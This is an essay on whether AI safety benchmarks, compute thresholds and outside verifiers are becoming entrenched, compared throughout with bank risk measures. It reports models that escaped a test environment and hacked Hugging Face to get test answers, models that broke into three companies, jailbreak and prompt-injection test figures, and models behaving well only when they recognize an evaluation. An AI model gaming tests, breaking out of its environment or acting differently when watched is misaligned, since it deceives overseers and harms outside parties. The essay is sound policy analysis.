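OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the old content test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced it with a test designed to give lower scores, which it used again for GPT-5.6. This is evidence against the idea that developers keep tests because they produce flattering numbers. OpenAI had little to lose by dropping the old test, though, since no capital requirement depended on the result.

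BBQ is the clearest case of a test that developers kept despite known faults. Yu and colleagues criticize its questions for being too abstract. One describes a slim patient and an obese patient and asks which has healthy habits, which is unlike anything a doctor would ask an AI system. Anthropic still gave BBQ its own section in a system card in June 2026. There are reasonable grounds for keeping it. Bias measures are among those that depend least on general capability, and an unchanged test lets a developer compare a new model with its older ones. BBQ seems to have been kept more for this comparison than because it was entrenched. Anthropic also reports political bias separately, so it doesn't rely on BBQ alone.

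### The cost of replacing a test

Frequent changes to tests make it hard to see progress. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT-5.6* that changes in method had made many of that model's measurements incompatible with those in earlier system cards. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and reruns some older models on its new tests for comparison.

Even that comparison can favor the new model. OpenAI made Astra's fixed jailbreak set from attacks that its attacker programs had designed to beat past GPT models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail against 5% of all attacks, and the failures are unrelated. If the test contains only attacks that beat the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one 95%, although they are equally robust. OpenAI warns that older models should be expected to score low on this set. Its other test, in which attackers adapt to each model's answers, should be less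 prone to this problem, and Astra improved on that one too.

A test near its ceiling can also be informative. On one set of prompt-injection attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 98% chance of getting through at least once at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is much higher than it looks from the score. Small samples add uncertainty. A developer whose model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.6%.

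### The coding test that lost its value

Capability benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects. Scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year, according to The Decoder's (2026) summary of Stanford HAI's report. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

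Developers had harder tests to move to. In October the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest among the models it compares.

Developers have a stronger commercial reason to replace capability tests than safety tests. Once every model scores nearly 100% on a coding test, nobody can use it to show that the next model is better. But companies would like to publish safety scores of nearly 100%, so we might expect safety tests to stay in use longer. Stanford's two lists offer some support for this, since four of the nine capability tests date from 2025 and none of the safety tests do.

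But the difference in turnover is smaller than this argument implies. OpenAI replaced its own content test when scores reached the ceiling, just as it gave up on the coding test. Old capability tests also stay in use. Stanford's list still includes MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, and the same report used SWE-bench Verified to illustrate a year of progress. A clearer difference is that developers report many of the same capability tests but few of the same safety tests. A company that leaves out BBQ, as most of its competitors do, is therefore less likely to face questions than one that leaves out a standard coding result.

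### Old tests that other people still need

Datasets can stay in circulation after their creators withdraw them. *The Problem of Zombie Datasets* (Corry, Sridharan and colleagues, 2021) followed several well-known image collections that their owners had withdrawn or cut down for legal, ethical or technical reasons. Researchers went on citing the collections, and copies and derived versions remained online. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of any central place to announce a withdrawal.

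Safety datasets survive in a similar way, because researchers build new ones from old ones. Röttger and colleagues found 59 safety datasets from 2024, of which 34 took some or all of their material from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023. Larger test collections also reuse older datasets. TruthfulQA was part of four of the nine popular collections that Röttger and colleagues examined, so a developer's model may still be tested on TruthfulQA even if the developer never mentions it.

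Outside graders have their own reasons to keep a test. The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine AI companies partly on four sets of safety benchmarks, including AIR 2024, which McGregor and colleagues gave 4 out of 100 for longevity. The institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition so that readers can follow each company over time. Changing the benchmarks would interrupt that record. The benchmarks therefore also have comparison value for the grader, which companies can't remove by choosing different tests for their own system cards.

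Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that people often describe AI evaluations as if they were technical standards, which experts agree on through a recognized body. In practice, the companies that build AI also design and promote many of the evaluations. A developer can therefore withdraw its own test for good or bad reasons, and OpenAI retired its content test without asking anyone. Nobody can withdraw BBQ in this way, because its questions are public and anyone can go on using them.

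## Laws, auditors and company policies that now depend on AI evaluations

AI companies could stop reporting a discredited safety benchmark without waiting for a legislature to act, because the main laws on advanced AI require companies to assess their models but do not name the tests. The laws do specify the amount of training compute that determines which developers they cover. Several proposals would have licensed private organizations judge companies' safety, and those organizations would have to commit to particular tests.

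### What the rules name

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how, listing methods such as benchmarks, deliberate attacks on the model, and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Developers who sign the code must use methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is optional, developers can show compliance in other ways, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

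interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* describes the dilemma behind this wording. A rule that names a test may be obsolete before it takes effect, but a vague rule leaves companies unsure what to do. "State of the art" changes its meaning as methods improve, so nobody has to amend the code when a test wears out. A developer that kept relying on a discredited benchmark would be breaking its commitment. The 1996 VaR rules worked the other way, because a bank that wanted to base its capital on a better measure needed a new rule.

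Even with a named test, two companies could publish very different scores for equally capable models, because scores depend on how the test is run. The code requires developers to use methods that bring out what a model can really do, such as giving it better tools or more computing time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with the published testing of eight AI companies. One reported practice is to count a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of five attempts. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts succeeds 67% of the time by that measure.

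California leaves even more to the companies. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer of advanced models with more than $500m in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in one incident. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, the company chooses its own methods but must follow the ones it publishes. These include its tests and its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The penalty for not following them is up to $1m per violation.

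A benchmark therefore becomes binding in California only if a company writes it into its own framework. To remove it, the company has to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. Companies also have a reason to avoid naming tests, because the state can fine a company that skips a benchmark it promised to run but would struggle to fine one that promised only "appropriate" evaluations.

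The companies already had such frameworks, and the legislature described them in its findings as an industry best practice. The law followed existing company practice, as the Basel Committee followed banks that were already using VaR. The thresholds in these frameworks tend to describe abilities. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI put a model in the "High" category for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company's staff decide which test results would show that.

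| Text | What it fixes | What would change if researchers discredited a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Kinds of evaluation, at the state of the art or better | Nothing in the code; signatories would have to stop relying on the test |
| California's SB 53 | A duty to publish a framework and follow it | Nothing in the law; a company that had named the test would publish a new framework |
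| Company frameworks | Thresholds that each company chooses | Whatever the company decides |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | An outcome, judged by licensed verifiers | The plans of verifiers that had listed the test |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related to California's law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act would override the parts of all three that deal with catastrophic risk.

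### Training compute

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is the only proxy for danger that legislators have written into law as a number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. About 11,600 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²⁶ in 100 days.

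The main criticism is that compute measures what went into a model, whereas the laws are concerned with what the model can do. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A developer that needed 10²⁶ operations today could match the result in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, a ninth of California's threshold. A few weeks later, it could do so below the EU's threshold too. Meanwhile, cheaper chips push more ordinary models over the thresholds. Raising a threshold exempts those models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

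California's legislators conceded in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge would have to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but could only raise it. The EU's rule is easier to correct in both directions. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite being over the threshold, and the Commission can use benchmark results, among other evidence, to designate a model that is under it.

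California's law also contains the best argument for using compute. By January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three. Benchmark scores do badly because they aren't available before training and depend on choices such as how many attempts to count. The threshold also only selects models for closer examination, so wrongly including a harmless one does little harm, while missing a dangerous one could do much more.

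A legislature starting from scratch would have the same reasons to choose compute thresholds, so they are not entrenched yet. But lawmakers also benefit from using the same number as each other. California's department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and adopt the federal definition where the law's purposes allow. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, California would have a legal reason to keep it even if its own experts preferred something else.

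### Licensed private verifiers

Models that meet a threshold still need someone to examine them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that neither governments nor companies can do this well alone. Governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. If industry writes the standards, companies end up settling questions that voters should decide, such as how much danger to accept for faster innovation. In a "regulatory market", the government sets the required outcome and licenses private regulators, and each company has to buy the services of one of them. The regulators compete to develop better methods.

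The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would apply a version of this to the largest AI companies. In September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would need a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had more than $5bn of revenue and spent at least $10bn on AI development. The system would work as follows:

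1. An organization that wants to be a verifier submits a plan to a new under secretary of commerce. It lists the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it will use and explains how it will keep them current.
2. The under secretary grants a license if the plan is adequate and the organization is independent of the AI industry.
3. The verifier examines the developer's safety measures and reports to the developer and the under secretary at least every six months.
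4. The developer has 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether they are adequate.
5. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the secretary of commerce, who can restrict or suspend the model.

The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20bn in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1tn. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, an expected loss of $10bn, and fails if it is 3%, an expected loss of $30bn. No benchmark can distinguish 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened. Banks' operational-risk models had a similar problem.

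Governments could not easily judge the verifiers by results either. If the models under a good verifier have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. A bad verifier, whose models have a 3% chance each year, still has a 74% chance of a clean record. Hadfield and Clark's proposal works better for frequent harms, such as fraudulent payments, because a government can count them. For catastrophes, the government would have to examine the verifiers' methods, which is the kind of technical work that Hadfield and Clark think governments do badly.

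Particular benchmarks would acquire legal force through the verifiers' plans. A verifier could lose its license if it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. If researchers discredited a benchmark in the plan, the verifier would have to amend the plan, and how quickly it could do so would depend on procedures that the under secretary has yet to write.

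The bill's liability rules could also keep a weak test in use. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that had met its legal obligations and followed the under secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. If that guidance recommended a benchmark, using it would be the legally safe choice for a verifier long after experts had lost confidence in it.

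States have taken different approaches to outside verification of AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes California's SB 813, which failed this session. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut enacted a pilot this spring that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has ordered a study.

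Full protection from liability would give a certificate a cash value. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a similar plan by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which companies that opt in to private certification would not be liable for their customers' misuse of models. If a developer faces a 2% chance each year of paying $500m in such damages, the certificate is worth $10m a year to it, even if the tests behind it are useless. The certificate would work much like Partnoy's regulatory license.

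### Who pays the verifier

The Institute for Law & AI objects that under these plans developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. The pressure to please clients could be stronger than it was for the agencies, because so few developers are large enough to need a verifier. A verifier with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left.

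The FRONTIER Act also requires developers to undergo a separate annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the under secretary and requires an annual report to Congress on their independence. But even with a fixed fee, a developer could move to a more lenient verifier the next year. The under secretary could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but that would be awkward if only a few verifiers existed and developers were legally required to have one.

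Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies pay perhaps 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company spending $100bn would contribute $50m, and it could not punish a strict assessor by hiring another. This addresses the conflict of interest in companies hiring their own assessors better than a fixed fee does, but the assessors' independence would then depend on who ran the fund.

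Supporters of verifiers reply that the present arrangement is worse. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) cites two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, but no independent institution existed to confirm what had happened in either case or to make the companies disclose it. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the verifier model and backed SB 813, but this does not weaken the point about disclosure.

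In this case, tests failed publicly, and the proposed remedy was more evaluation by different people. Officials responded similarly to the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, by asking hedge funds for more VaR figures.

In September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that others in the industry had objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. OpenAI may sincerely want supervision, but it would also gain if its existing tests became the accepted ones, because competitors would then have to run them too.

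### Insurance instead of verifiers

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a reason to estimate a developer's risk accurately, because they would lose money if they underestimated it. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers sometimes have more reason to pay for safety than their customers do. Suppose a $10,000 sprinkler system would cut one house's expected fire losses by $6,000 and its neighbors' by $8,000. The owner wouldn't buy it, but an insurer that covers the whole street would save $14,000 and should be willing to pay for it.

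Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which developers above a compute threshold would pay a fee for every training run. The fee would be based on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw number of operations for improvements in method and so would address one criticism of compute thresholds. But if the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for runs with equal effective compute. The fee would also put a price on a proxy for risk for the first time, giving every developer a financial interest in how regulators calculated that proxy, as banks had with VaR.

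The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are excluding AI from their policies. They lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large the losses are. The institute recommends a national database of incidents, licensed verifiers, and federal cover for catastrophes too large for the private market. Freedman and Hadfield also expect verification to make insurance possible, so the two proposals may depend on each other.

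Federal cover would weaken the case for using insurance to impose discipline. If a policy paid the first $1bn and the government paid the rest, the insurer would lose $1bn whether a catastrophe cost $1bn or $1tn. The premium would then have the same defect as VaR, because it would not reflect how far losses might exceed the cutoff.

### Borrowing from bank stress tests

Governments could also run the tests themselves, as central banks do. Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has regularly calculated whether large banks would survive a hypothetical recession, and it has limited the payouts of banks that did badly. It changes the scenario every year, and for years it kept its models secret so that banks could not arrange their portfolios to pass. If a public body wrote new, undisclosed AI tests each year, developers could no longer train on the questions or choose the examiner, though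 a model could still recognize that it was being tested.

The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market, ran an earlier stress test whose workings were public. The regulator had to disclose any change to the model in full, and it did not update the model with newer data. House prices fell by 13% in the test's harshest scenario and by about 18% in the crisis. Both companies had passed the test, but they then needed about $190bn of public money.

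The Federal Reserve could also be strict because presidents cannot easily dismiss its officials. The commerce secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, who would have much less protection from a government that wanted its AI companies to move faster.

### AI and finance, cause by cause

| Cause of survival | VaR and credit ratings | Safety benchmarks | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
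| Rules | Set capital requirements and permitted investments | No rule names one | Decides which developers the laws cover |
| Comparison value | High for traders, funds and supervisors | Low among developers, higher for outside graders | High for lawmakers who want matching rules |
| Profit from the number | Less capital, larger trading limits | Publicity | Fewer duties for models below the threshold |
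| Shared blame | Risk officers are safer using what others use | Could arise through official guidance or court cases | Little so far |
| Lack of a substitute | Partial substitutes exist, at a cost | New tests appear every year | Nothing else is known before training |

The biggest difference is that a bank that reported a lower VaR needed less capital, whereas a developer that reports a better safety score saves no money directly. The score may still help in other ways. Abdu and Jacobs note that evaluations serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation, and that a number can make a company's own judgment look neutral. Those benefits are real but vague, and a company can get them as easily from a new test as from an old one.

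Fear of blame could influence which tests developers run, even without a new statute. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts decide negligence by asking what reasonable practice would have been. A developer facing a lawsuit would want to show that it had run the standard tests, and it would have to explain why it had dropped any of them, even a bad one.

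Customers could also make an AI evaluation hard to replace. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit to promote AI audits, expects that large businesses buying AI models, or insurers, may start to demand audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). If thousands of purchase contracts named one certificate, buyers and sellers would have to renegotiate every contract to replace it. LIBOR was hard to end for the same reason, and credit ratings are hard to replace because fund mandates refer to them.

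### Whether entrenchment is under way

The evidence mostly suggests that laws, auditors and company policies won't keep individual discredited benchmarks in use. No law names a benchmark, no score sets a cost like a capital requirement, and tests stop being useful so quickly that developers have to replace many of them anyway. A company can also decide on its own to drop a benchmark from its system card. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

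There is a stronger case that evaluation as a practice is becoming entrenched. The EU code, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act assume that testing can show whether a model is dangerous, and the companies do most of that testing. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this reliance on evaluations moves decisions from public bodies to the companies' experts. Yet the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Outside verifiers would face the same difficulty because they would use many of the same methods.

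Discrediting evaluation itself would therefore be far more disruptive than discrediting a single test. If researchers showed that the most capable models behave well whenever they recognize an evaluation, and that nobody could prevent them from recognizing it, replacing one benchmark with another would not help. Signatories of the EU code have to minimize deception by the model during testing, and they could no longer claim to do so. Californian companies would still have to publish assessments, and licensed verifiers would still have to report every six months. Lawmakers could turn to limits that don't depend on how a model behaves in tests, such as restricting compute or who may use a model, but only the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to providing for that.
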